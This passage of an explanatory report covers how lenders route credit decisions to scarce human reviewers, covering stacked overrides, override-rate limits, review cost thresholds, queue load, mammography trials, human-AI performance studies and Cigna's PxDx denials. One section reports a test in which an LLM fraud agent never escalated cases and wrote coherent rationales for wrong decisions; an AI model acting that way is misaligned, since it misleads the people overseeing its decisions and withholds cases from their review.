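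The case for the flip test therefore rests on its logic and the invented examples. A lender could try both the flip test and the share rule on past applications whose inputs staff later verified, and count how many of the known errors each would have selected. If each rule selected 100 applications, and an error had changed the decision in 4 of those selected by the share rule and 15 of those selected by the flip test, the lender would have a reason to prefer the flip test. To estimate how many errors both rules missed, the lender would need to check a random sample of the applications that neither selected.

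## When do overrides add up to an exception of their own?

A reviewer who waives one requirement usually looks only at that requirement. In the earlier example of stacked overrides, an applicant scored 4%, but one employee had waived her proof of income and another had let her exceed the repayment cap.

Overrides can also accumulate across cases. The lender's response should depend on where they accumulate:

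- If one case has several overrides, a senior reviewer should consider the case as a whole.
- If one person or branch overrides unusually often, someone should check that person's or branch's decisions.
- If staff keep overriding the same rule or the same kind of score, the owner of the rule or model should check whether it is wrong.

### Several overrides on one case

In this invented example, waiving one requirement multiplies an applicant's odds of default by 1.5. A 4% probability of default means odds of 0.04 / 0.96, or about 0.042.

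| Overrides | Odds of default | Default probability | What the main rule does at that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.042 | 4.0% | Approves |
| One | 0.063 | 5.9% | Approves |
| Two | 0.094 | 8.6% | Sends to review |
| Three | 0.141 | 12.3% | Declines |

Any two of the overrides take the applicant past the 8% cut-off, though no single one does. The software still shows 4% because the model doesn't use the waivers as inputs, so her case never falls in the score band for review.

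A count of overrides is a crude measure of this risk. Two overrides would raise an applicant's score from 0.5% to only 1.1%, and would take an applicant past 8% only if the score started above about 3.7%. The lender could instead multiply each applicant's odds by a factor for each requirement waived, but it would need a reliable factor for every one. A count avoids that problem but sends some very safe applicants to a senior reviewer.

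The table assumes that the overrides are independent, meaning that each multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not the others are present. This assumption is about the overrides' effects, so it can hold even if a lenient manager tends to grant them together. It can fail if the overrides share a cause. For example, an applicant who started her job two months ago may need one waiver for having too few payslips and another for not meeting a minimum employment period. If the new job is the only source of extra risk, and it multiplies her odds by 1.5, her probability after both waivers is 5.9%.

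One override can also make another riskier. Suppose an applicant states an income of $4,000 a month, and his repayments would be $1,840, or 46% of that. One employee allows this because it is not far above the 40% cap, and another waives the proof of income. If he really earns $3,400, his repayments are 54% of his income, which the first employee might not have allowed. If the two waivers together triple the odds of default, his probability of default rises from 4% to 11.1%.

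Past loans may not show which of these patterns applies. Among 200 loans that scored 4% and had both waivers, the lender would expect about 12 defaults if the second waiver added nothing, 17 if the effects were independent, and 22 if the waivers tripled the odds. The standard deviation is about 4, so 15 defaults would fit either of the first two patterns. The senior reviewer therefore has to ask why each override was necessary and whether one of them relied on a fact that another left unchecked.

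### A complete stacked-override rule

The lender's rule might read as follows, with invented details.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Stacked overrides, version 1 |
| Condition | An application, or a group of linked applications, has two or more counted overrides, and the lender has not yet paid out the latest loan |
| One override | One policy requirement, or one decision supported by the score, that an employee sets aside in the applicant's favor |
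| Time window | The 12 months ending on the date of the latest override |
| Linked applications | Those with the same applicant, co-borrower or payout account, including withdrawn and declined applications |
| Who may approve the next override | The head of credit risk for the second; the head of credit risk and the chief risk officer together for the third and later ones |
| Who may not | Anyone who sold the loan or granted the first override |
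| Evidence shown | Every override with its reason, author and date; the score; all linked applications |
| Default action | The lender pays nothing until the approver records a decision |

Each waived requirement counts as one override, even if a single decision waives several requirements or several employees sign the same waiver. If an employee waives the requirement for payslips and the applicant later sends them, the waiver stays in the log but no longer counts toward the limit. The FDIC notes that banks often keep an exception code after the condition behind it has ended so that they can compare those loans with others. It tells examiners to check whether removing codes distorts the tracking.

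The rule needs its own definition of an override because bank supervisors define the word differently. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks, and its *Guide to internal models* covers the risk ratings they use to calculate capital. The ECB (2026) doesn't treat overruling an internal policy as an override, although it tells banks to document and report such decisions. By that definition, the applicant with the waived proof of income and the waived cap has no overrides.

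The rule counts only overrides in the applicant's favor, since the danger is a loan riskier than its score indicates. The ECB similarly advises banks to place tighter limits on overrides that improve a rating than on those that worsen it.

The FDIC warns that exceptions that seem harmless individually can add considerably to risk in aggregate, but it is describing a bank's whole portfolio and doesn't say how many exceptions are too many for one loan. The limit of two in this rule comes from the invented odds, and a lender with different factors might choose another number. The lender also has to consider the senior reviewer's time. If 60 applications a month reached a second override and each took 24 minutes, the head of credit risk would spend 24 hours a month on them.

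### How staff can avoid the count

An employee can split a case to keep each part under the waiver limit. Suppose an applicant wants $12,000 and needs two waivers. The employee submits two $6,000 applications at different branches, a week apart, and each branch grants one waiver. The second branch may not find the first loan in the credit file, because lenders usually update those files monthly, according to the FDIC. It would then also apply the repayment cap to too small a debt. The lender can catch this by matching applications by applicant and payout account, which brings the waiver count to two.

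The FDIC expects examiners to review how a bank adds up related credit exposures, and it lists detecting duplicate applications as one way to prevent fraud. Matching on a weak identifier such as a shared address would also link flatmates with unrelated loans.

Staff may also withdraw an application after its first override and start again, which is why the rule includes withdrawn applications. They may record two waivers as one, under a vague reason such as "general". Or they may edit the income until the repayments fit the cap, leaving no override to record. The software can find many of these cases if it stores the result of every policy check each time someone saves the application. Before the lender pays out the loan, the software matches each failed check to a recorded override, and someone has to explain any failed check without a match.

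Waiting for the window to close is harder to prevent, but it shows up in the timing of second overrides. If five customers a month receive a second override in the tenth, eleventh and twelfth months after their first, and 30 receive one in the thirteenth, staff are probably delaying cases.

EU rules prohibit banks from splitting one material change to a capital model into several smaller ones, and the ECB adds that banks should not combine unrelated changes so that their effects cancel out. By analogy, a lender counting overrides should not let a strict decision on one part of an application offset a waiver on another.

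### Override rates and the reported 10% limit

The lender has to calculate rates to find overrides that accumulate across cases. In the earlier example, reviewers overrode the score 272 times in a month. That is 2.7% of the 10,000 applications but 23% of the 1,200 reviews. Neither figure includes waivers of policy requirements, which the lender has to count separately for each requirement.

The FDIC says that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off score and makes it harder to measure how well the scoring system works. It accepts that the override rate may rise temporarily for business reasons, for instance while staff learn to trust a new system. Its examiners look at the number and types of overrides, whether managers review the reports, and how the loans perform. Its chapters on underwriting and scoring set no numerical limit.

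Some bankers have nevertheless heard of a 10% limit. A reader of the trade newsletter Compliance Action (1999) asked whether examiners would look for discrimination at a lender that overrode more than 10% of its scores. The newsletter replied that this was "more or less right" according to "word on the street", at least for the OCC, but that the figure was not in the examination procedures and could change. It suggested that lenders set their own threshold for auditing overrides at 5% or less.

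This is weak evidence for a guideline even in 1999, and it isn't law. The newsletter also doesn't define the denominator, so the invented lender's rate could be far below 10% or more than twice that.

In April 2026, the OCC rescinded guidance that included its bulletin warning about excessive overrides (OCC, 1997). Orrick reports that the replacement guidance no longer discusses override analysis in detail. The lender may still use 5% or 10% as an internal trigger for an audit, as long as its policy defines the rate and doesn't present the figure as a regulatory limit.

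The ECB requires more of the banks whose capital models it supervises. They should analyse overrides every year and set quantitative thresholds for doing so. Their policies should also limit the share of ratings that staff may override and how far staff may raise a rating, but each bank chooses its own limits. These provisions were in the guide by its July 2025 revision, since the June 2026 release only removed material on a different estimate. The ECB expects fewer overrides of consumer ratings because they are more standardised, so a consumer lender can adopt the methods more readily than the limits.

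### Repeated overrides by one person or branch

Suppose the three reviewers each receive 400 cases a month at random and together approve 120 applicants above the cut-off. If they behaved alike, each would approve about 40, and any of them would seldom exceed 50 by chance. A reviewer who approves 65 is therefore deciding cases differently from the others. However, if the lender sends him all the self-employed applicants, it has to compare his decisions with others' decisions on similar cases before drawing that conclusion.

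Unequal override rates can mean that equally risky applicants get different treatment. American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* quotes a warning about this risk. The speaker accepted, though, that a bank might use overrides to expand one kind of lending if it applied them fairly and equally. Compliance Action advised lenders to look for patterns by branch and by loan officer. Override rates at small branches need careful interpretation, because just two overrides among 20 applicants produce a rate of 10%.

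A reviewer's high override rate is a reason to check their decisions, but it doesn't show that those decisions are bad. Angelova and colleagues found that better and weaker judges overrode an algorithm about equally often. Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, as a bank quoted it in a question to the European Banking Authority (EBA), requires banks with their own capital models to analyze how overridden exposures perform, including those overridden "by a particular person".

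*Model Management Best Practices*, a blog post from the credit-scoring company FICO, gives a benchmark for low-side overrides, which should perform no worse than accounts just on the accepted side of the cut-off. For the invented lender, that means applicants scoring between 7% and 8%. If about 7.5% of them default, the reviewer's 65 approvals should produce about five defaults, but anything from one to nine would be unsurprising. To judge whether his approvals meet the benchmark, the lender would need many months of his decisions, and then two years to learn the outcomes.

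A second reviewer can decide a sample of the same files without knowing the first decision. Similarly, when ratings depend mainly on human judgment, the ECB expects banks to have different analysts independently re-rate a representative sample. Disagreement shows where the written guidance leaves too much open, but not which reviewer is right.

### Repeated overrides of one rule or score

Counting overrides by reviewer helps to separate a problem with a rule from a problem with a person. Suppose each of the three reviewers handles 50 applications a month that breach the repayment cap. If they approve 37, 39 and 36, the lender should examine the cap. If they approve 11, 12 and 46, it should start with the third reviewer's files.

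The reasons for overrides matter as much as their number. FICO recommends a reason code for every override and advises against codes such as "miscellaneous". The ECB tells banks to look for situations that systematically lead staff to adjust ratings, because such a pattern may justify adding an input to the model. For example, if reviewers keep approving seasonal workers after seeing their annual earnings, the model may need annual earnings as an input.

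The ECB says too many overrides can be a strong sign of a weak model, but a bank can't tell from the number of overrides alone whether to change the model or restrict overrides. The ECB also tells banks to compare how well the ratings separate safe from risky borrowers before and after the overrides. If the overrides consistently improve the ratings, the bank has a reason to change the model. If they don't, the ECB expects the bank to tighten its policy on overrides.

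Overrides also affect calibration. A bank that groups borrowers into risk grades must estimate each grade's probability of default. Suppose the model puts 1,000 borrowers in a grade and 40 default, while staff move another 100 into it from a riskier grade and 8 of those default. The grade's default rate is 4% without the moved borrowers and about 4.4% with them. The EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017) call for banks to calibrate after applying overrides. The EBA said in reply to a bank's question that leaving overrides out could bias the estimates. If a new model makes the old grades unusable, the bank has to adjust its estimate as far as it can and add a margin for the remaining uncertainty.

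A lender can also reduce its override count without reducing its risk. If it raised the repayment cap from 40% to 46%, many waivers would become ordinary approvals of the same loans. The FDIC accepts that a bank may revise a policy after many exceptions, but it tells examiners to assess how the revision affects risk. It also treats a lack of exceptions as a possible warning sign, because the policy may be too general for most loans to breach.

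## How should thresholds be set when reviewers are few?

Every rule described so far sends cases to the same three reviewers, who together can handle 1,200 a month. A threshold that looks sensible on its own may still send them more cases than they can handle once cases from the other rules are counted. The lender first has to know which cases are worth reviewing, and then how many of those its reviewers can finish without long delays.

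### When a review is worth its cost

The usual starting point is a 1970 paper by Chow. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) explains that Chow worked out when a predictor should withhold a prediction if each refusal carries an explicit penalty. A version for human review also has to allow for the reviewer's mistakes.

Let *m* be the probability that the model is wrong about a case, *r* the probability that the reviewer is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *c* the cost of a review. If the system decides alone, the expected loss is *mL*. If a reviewer decides, it is *rL* + *c*. Review is cheaper when

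(*m* − *r*) × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *m* > *r* + *c*/*L*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lender's software judges whether payslips are genuine. Accepting a fake payslip or rejecting a genuine one costs $1,000, reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, and a 24-minute review costs $15. A review is worthwhile when the software's chance of being wrong is above 0.05 + 15/1,000, or 6.5%. At 10%, a review saves $50 on average and costs $15. At 6%, it saves only $10, so the system should decide alone.

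Most of that threshold comes from the reviewers' own mistakes. If they never erred, the threshold would be 1.5%, and if they erred 10% of the time, it would be 11.5%. A lender that underestimates *r* will therefore send far too many cases to review. The reviewers' error rate also varies between cases, since a payslip that is hard for the software may be hard for a person too. If the software has a 15% chance of being wrong and the reviewer 14%, review lowers the chance of error by only one percentage point, which isn't worth $15.

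### When one mistake costs more than the other

A loan decision has no single *L*, because the two possible mistakes can have different costs. For example, approving an applicant who defaults might cost the lender $4,600, while declining one who would have repaid might cost $400 in lost profit. For an applicant with default probability *p*, the expected cost is then $4,600*p* for approving and $400(1 − *p*) for declining. These are equal when *p* is 8%, so the cut-off belongs there. If both mistakes cost $1,000, the cut-off would be 50%, and the 6.5% rule would send every applicant with a default probability between 6.5% and 93.5% to a reviewer.

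A 5% error rate is also unrealistic here, because reviewers can't tell from a bank statement who will lose a job next year. Suppose instead that they approve half of the applicants who would default and decline a third of those who would repay. A review then costs 2,300*p* + 133(1 − *p*) + 15 dollars.

| Default probability | Approve | Decline | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $276 | $376 | $278 |
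| 7% | $322 | $372 | $300 |
| 8% | $368 | $368 | $322 |
| 9% | $414 | $364 | $343 |
| 10% | $460 | $360 | $365 |

Review is the cheapest choice from about 6.1% to 9.8%, close to the lender's band of 6% to 10%. If a default cost twice as much, the cut-off would fall to 4.2% and the band would run from about 3.1% to 5.2%. A lender that starts making larger loans should therefore recalculate the whole band, even if its model and reviewers haven't changed.

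### Adding up the load

The cost rule shows which reviews are worthwhile, but the reviewers may not have time for all of them. These are the invented lender's monthly figures.

| Source of work | Number |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar cases | 300 |
| Dominant inputs | 400 |
| Stacked overrides | 100 |
| Score band | 500 |
| Times that a rule fires | 1,300 |
| Distinct cases | 1,000 |
| Random audits | 180 |
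| Total reviews | 1,180 |
| Capacity | 1,200 |

The stacked overrides count because a reviewer prepares each file before the head of credit risk makes the decision. The 180 audits cover 2% of the 9,000 applications that no rule selects, and the lender uses them to learn about cases it would otherwise never examine.

The rules fire 1,300 times on 1,000 cases because some cases meet several conditions. For example, 700 cases might trigger one rule each and 300 might trigger two. One reviewer can deal with all of a case's triggers together, so counting triggers would overstate the work. It would also overstate how many reviews dropping a rule would remove. If 150 of the 400 dominant-input cases also trigger another rule, dropping the dominant-input rule removes only 250 reviews.

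The plan requires 1,180 reviews a month against a capacity of 1,200, leaving room for only 20 more. It omits the 90 applicants a month who, in the earlier example, contest an automatic decline. The lender may be legally required to review those cases, and including them brings the total to 1,270, which is 70 over capacity.

### Why a nearly full queue is slow

A simple queueing model treats the three reviewers as one very fast reviewer who finishes a case every eight minutes. It assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times vary widely around their average (technically, that they follow an exponential distribution). The mean time a case spends in the system, including its own review, is then

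service time / (1 − load),

where load is the share of capacity in use. At 80% load, this is 5 service times, or 40 minutes. At 90% it is 10. At the lender's 98.3%, it is 60 service times, which is 480 minutes or one full working day.

In this model, an average of one day still means that about 14% of cases, or some 160 a month, would miss the two-day limit in the score-band rule. At 80% load, practically none would.

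If every review took exactly the same time, the wait before a review would be half as long as in the model. Waits will be longer than in the model if applications arrive in bursts, as they may after an advertising campaign. A queue this full can also take many months to settle at its average, so one quiet month is weak evidence about the next.

If one of the three reviewers takes a week's leave at the planned load, 295 cases arrive that week and the other two reviewers can clear 200, leaving a backlog of 95. The full team can clear only five more cases a week than arrive, so it needs 19 weeks to catch up. At 80% load, the backlog would be 40 cases, and the team would clear it the following week.

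To reach 80%, the lender has to cut its reviews from 1,180 to 960. It should drop the least valuable ones, which in the score band are those near the edges. Suppose half of the 500 band cases score between 7% and 9%. Narrowing the band to that range releases the other 250, but 30 of those still go to review under other rules, so the lender saves 220 reviews. Those reviews were worth about $24 each before subtracting the reviewer's $15, or $5,200 a month in total. A fourth reviewer who handled 400 cases at $15 each would cost $6,000, so narrowing the band is the better choice here.

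The lender gets nearly the same band if it keeps the cost rule but sets the cost of each review at $36 instead of $15. The higher figure represents the value of the other work a scarce reviewer could be doing. The lender can use the same figure for every rule, so that it doesn't keep less valuable reviews under one rule while dropping more valuable ones under another.

### Priorities, time limits and defaults

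Putting some cases first makes the others wait longer, because it adds no reviewer time. In the same model at 98.3% load, if 240 of the 1,180 cases are urgent and go to the front of the queue, they wait about 10 minutes for a review to begin. The other 940 wait nearly 10 hours, up from about 8.

Cases with a legal deadline or a frozen customer account should go first. Ranking the rest by expected saving per minute of review is sensible. Confirming an income might take 6 minutes and save $30, while a score-band review takes 24 minutes and, at 8%, saves $61 before the reviewer's pay, so the income check saves about twice as much per minute. The software should also raise a case's priority as it ages, or an applicant with a low-value case could wait until the 30-day notification limit.

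A lender may be tempted to skip random audits in a busy week because no customer is waiting for them. But the audits are useful largely because every unselected case has a planned chance of being examined, and skipping audits lowers that chance.

Defaulting to human review is safe only if few cases need it. The lender receives about 500 applications a working day. If its model failed for one day and all 500 went to the reviewers, they would have more than eight days of extra work. The lender would do better to send only urgent applications to a person and score the rest when the model is running again.

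### Thresholds in breast screening

Some of the best evidence on routing by score comes from mammography, where radiologists examine X-ray images of the breast for cancer. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every examination, which is hard to staff when radiologists are scarce. The Swedish MASAI trial used an AI score to decide which examinations needed a second reading.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports trial results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, after a first look, the software's marks on suspicious areas.

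| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings relative to its size. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which cover cancers that appeared between screenings. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's requirement that the rate with AI support be no more than 20% worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

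This is strong evidence because the trial was large and randomized, but it doesn't support leaving low-scoring cases to software alone, since a radiologist read every examination. The trial also can't separate the effect of the routing from that of the marks, which may have helped radiologists see more cancers.

The trial also had a safe default: the 342 examinations in the AI group that the software failed to analyse received ordinary double reading. The hospitals could handle the extra reading because these examinations were under 1% of the group. The makers had set the score so that about a tenth of examinations would fall at each level, but only 7.2% scored 10. A lender should expect similar gaps between the number of cases it plans to review and the number that arrive.

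Germany's PRAIM study, reported in Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, used two thresholds. The software labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal" and attached a "safety net" to the most suspicious. The developers used older data to set the thresholds so that about 60% of examinations would be labelled normal and 1.5% would trigger the safety net. Radiologists first read the images without the safety net. If they judged a triggered examination unsuspicious, an alert showed them the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

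| Step in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| All examinations | 260,739 |
| Safety net triggered | 3,959 |
| Alert shown | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among examinations the software had labelled normal.

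After statistical adjustment, detection was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI support. The adjustment was needed because PRAIM didn't assign examinations at random. Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and some used it for the "normal" examinations, then switched to other software for the harder ones. Eisemann and colleagues weighted the data to correct for this, and their checks supported the result. MASAI is still better evidence of the AI's causal effect.

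They also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal, readings would have fallen by 56.7% and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. No hospital tried this, and the 20 cancers would have gone undetected at that screening.

PRAIM also shows why a lender should measure its review load in minutes. The median reading took 16 seconds for an examination labelled normal, 30 seconds for one with no label and 99 seconds for one with the safety net. A rule that selects few cases can still take a lot of time if those cases are slow to review.

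A software update can also mean that a threshold needs to be reset. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of one product on past examinations. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under a rule like MASAI's, the two versions would send different women to a second radiologist. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's system ran at 12 sites without affecting care, the new data differed enough that the threshold needed recalibration. If a model update raised the lender's score-band cases from 500 to 600, the planned load could reach 1,280, more than its reviewers can handle.

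### An AI agent between the model and the reviewer

A firm with few reviewers might have an AI agent investigate uncertain cases and send only the most doubtful to people. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tested this on synthetic mobile payments. The agent, a large language model, could look up the transaction, the fraud model's score and the main reasons for it, the linked accounts and similar past cases. It then answered "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate".

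The test used 60 cases with middling scores, half of them fraudulent. The agent got 39 right, while a rule that labeled every case with a score of at least 0.5 as fraud got 43 right. The agent never chose to escalate, and it wrote a coherent rationale even when it replaced a correct decision with a wrong one.

Sharma then tried a written rule that escalated a case to a person if the agent disagreed with the fraud model and the score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule selected 2 of the 60 cases, and the agent was wrong about both. It left the other 58 to the agent, which got 19 of them wrong.

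Lowering the threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. The agent and the model disagreed on only eight cases, and the agent was wrong on six of them. Sending all eight to reviewers would still have missed the 15 errors on which the agent and the model agreed. Disagreement can't reveal shared mistakes, which are likely when the agent relies on the model's score.

The test used only 60 cases, and Sharma devised the rule after inspecting them, so the result can't establish how well such a rule would work elsewhere. Half of the cases were fraudulent, compared with about 0.1% of the full dataset, so the error rate wouldn't carry over to normal use either. The test does show that a low escalation rate doesn't indicate safety, since 33% of the 58 automated decisions were wrong, about five times the 6.5% threshold from the payslip example.

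### Letting a model choose the cases

A lender could use learned deferral instead of written rules. Doku traces the approach to Madras and colleagues (2018), who used it to improve the combined accuracy and fairness of people and software, and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who treated prediction and deferral as one problem. Mozannar and Sontag also developed training methods that approach the best possible routing as data accumulate.

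The ideal router in Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, picks the decision-maker *j* with the lowest expected cost for case *x*:

*r*\*(*x*) = argmin over *j* of E[loss*ⱼ* + fee*ⱼ* | *x*].

If the choices are the lender's model with no fee and a reviewer at $15, the router follows the same cost rule but estimates both error probabilities for each case. It might learn that reviewers improve greatly on the model when an applicant's late payments fall within a few weeks, as the tiler's did, and very little when a salaried applicant has the same score and an unremarkable file. A score band treats these two applicants alike. With several reviewers to choose from, the router can also learn which reviewers are better at which cases.

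Montreuil and colleagues extend the router so that it also chooses what extra information to buy for the expert. A lender might use this to decide whether a reviewer needs a paid income check. On two benchmark datasets, their method had the lowest average loss at every fee they tried when training used all the information sources. However, the benchmarks have no review queue, and the method's cost formula doesn't limit how many cases an expert takes. A lender could add a limit by raising the reviewer's fee, as with the $36 charge, until reviewers can handle the number of cases selected.

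The training data are a bigger obstacle. The method needs the correct answer for every training case and the decision each expert would have made without extra information. The invented lender has reviewers' decisions on about 12% of its applications, and it never learns whether declined applicants would have repaid. To train a router, it would have to pay reviewers to decide many ordinary applications as well.

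Doku gives a further reason for caution. He trained models to recognise "exceptions", defined as cases with unusually large prediction errors, in film-rating data. The models' AUROC was 0.71 on the training data but 0.61 to 0.62 on test data that differed from it. Overfitting may explain some of the drop, and film ratings are very different from loans. Still, exceptions are defined by the current model's errors, which change when the customers or the model change.

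Doku recommends setting thresholds on confidence instead, and gives a check that applies to any score band. Each time the lender tightens the threshold, the cases removed from automation should have a higher error rate than those that remain. If they don't, the extra reviews are making the automated decisions less accurate. In Doku's tests, confidence based on the number of past ratings did well when the problem was missing data, but when tastes changed over time, it failed the check as often as a random choice did.

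The lender would also find a learned router's choices harder to reproduce than those of a written rule. Repeating a choice requires the exact model file, inputs and software, and even then the lender has no reason to show that an applicant or auditor could dispute. Retraining may change who is selected even if nobody decided to change the policy. If the router also uses queue length, two identical applications can be routed differently on the same afternoon, so the log has to record the queue length as well.

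*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a model that answers "yes", "no" or "to be decided" and learns from examples when to give the last answer. The thresholds stay outside the model in a versioned policy, and the log records the probabilities, the model and policy versions and the final route, so staff can replay a decision or compare two policies without retraining. On 44,597 test cases, the model was right 82.6% of the time, and it did worst on the cases it should have deferred. The paper comes from the company that developed the model and doesn't test it in a working business. It also treats a needless deferral as usually less harmful than a wrong action, which is much less true when the review queue is nearly full.

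Written rules are probably better for a lender with three reviewers. If the lender wants to test a learned router, it could keep fixed rules for legal requirements and data checks and let the router rank only the score-band cases. Before relying on the router, the lender would record each case's rank and that day's cut-off, and compare the results with those of the written band.

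## How can a firm tell whether reviewers improve decisions?

The 5% reviewer error rate in the payslip example was an assumption. A real lender has to measure its reviewers' error rate and compare it with the software's error rate on the same cases.

### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer may accept a wrong recommendation, or may not look for a problem because the machine raised no alarm. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine gives an example of the second. In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The car had been in autonomous mode for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to become complacent, and it alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision.

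Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. A reviewer who distrusts self-employed applicants might accept every recommendation to decline them and question every recommendation to approve them, yet still have an override rate that looks normal.

Fatigue is simpler. By the nineteenth file of the day, a reviewer may skip the bank statements.

People also tend to miss what they rarely see. If one payslip in 200 is fake, a reviewer who has just cleared 150 genuine ones expects the next to be genuine too. She may do well in a training session where half the payslips are fake but much worse in her daily work.

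### People and software against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compares them using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by their standard deviation.

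People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64. But they did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). This shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a loan reviewer does.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

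| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing them the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

The same researchers have since automated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update also excludes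 simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis is more relevant to a lender that uses logistic regression.

Neither analysis shows that routing a few cases to people is a bad idea. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results, though the researchers call that finding exploratory. The main lesson for the lender is to compare its reviewers' decisions with the results of using the score alone, because a comparison with unaided reviewers would probably overstate how much the reviewers help.

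### An experiment with professional overseers

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human review catches discrimination by a machine. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated, others from one programmed to be fair.

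The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. An earlier abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues reported that participants followed 55% of the advice, whichever AI gave it. That figure doesn't show how much the advice changed their decisions, since they would have made some of the same ones without it. The earlier abstract also gave some indication of selective adherence, but the published one reports that participants' choices depended no more on their own preferences with AI than without it.

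The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. A reviewer who sees one applicant at a time may miss it, because discrimination often shows only when many decisions are compared. A lender should compare decisions itself rather than expect reviewers to notice the pattern.

### Cigna's PxDx process

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The article describes a process at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs, to sign the denial.

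According to internal records the reporters saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former doctor said signing 50 took about 10 seconds.

Cigna replied that PxDx is simple code matching, without algorithms or AI, and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said it automatically pays 94% of claims that go through the process, and that nobody is denied care because the review happens after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, a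 list that does not mention the patient's medical records.

The article's main example is Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to pay for. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent reviewer found the test necessary and Cigna paid. A commentary in the trade publication RACmonitor argues that this case is a poor example, though its author has little doubt that Cigna denies some claims it should pay. One reversal can't establish an error rate, and appeals in general can't either, because Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

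Policyholders sued Cigna in a California federal court in 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for denied benefits but let some of them proceed with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests. The plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. According to Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (2025), Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of this requirement, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling on a motion to dismiss (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025), when a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how the doctors worked.

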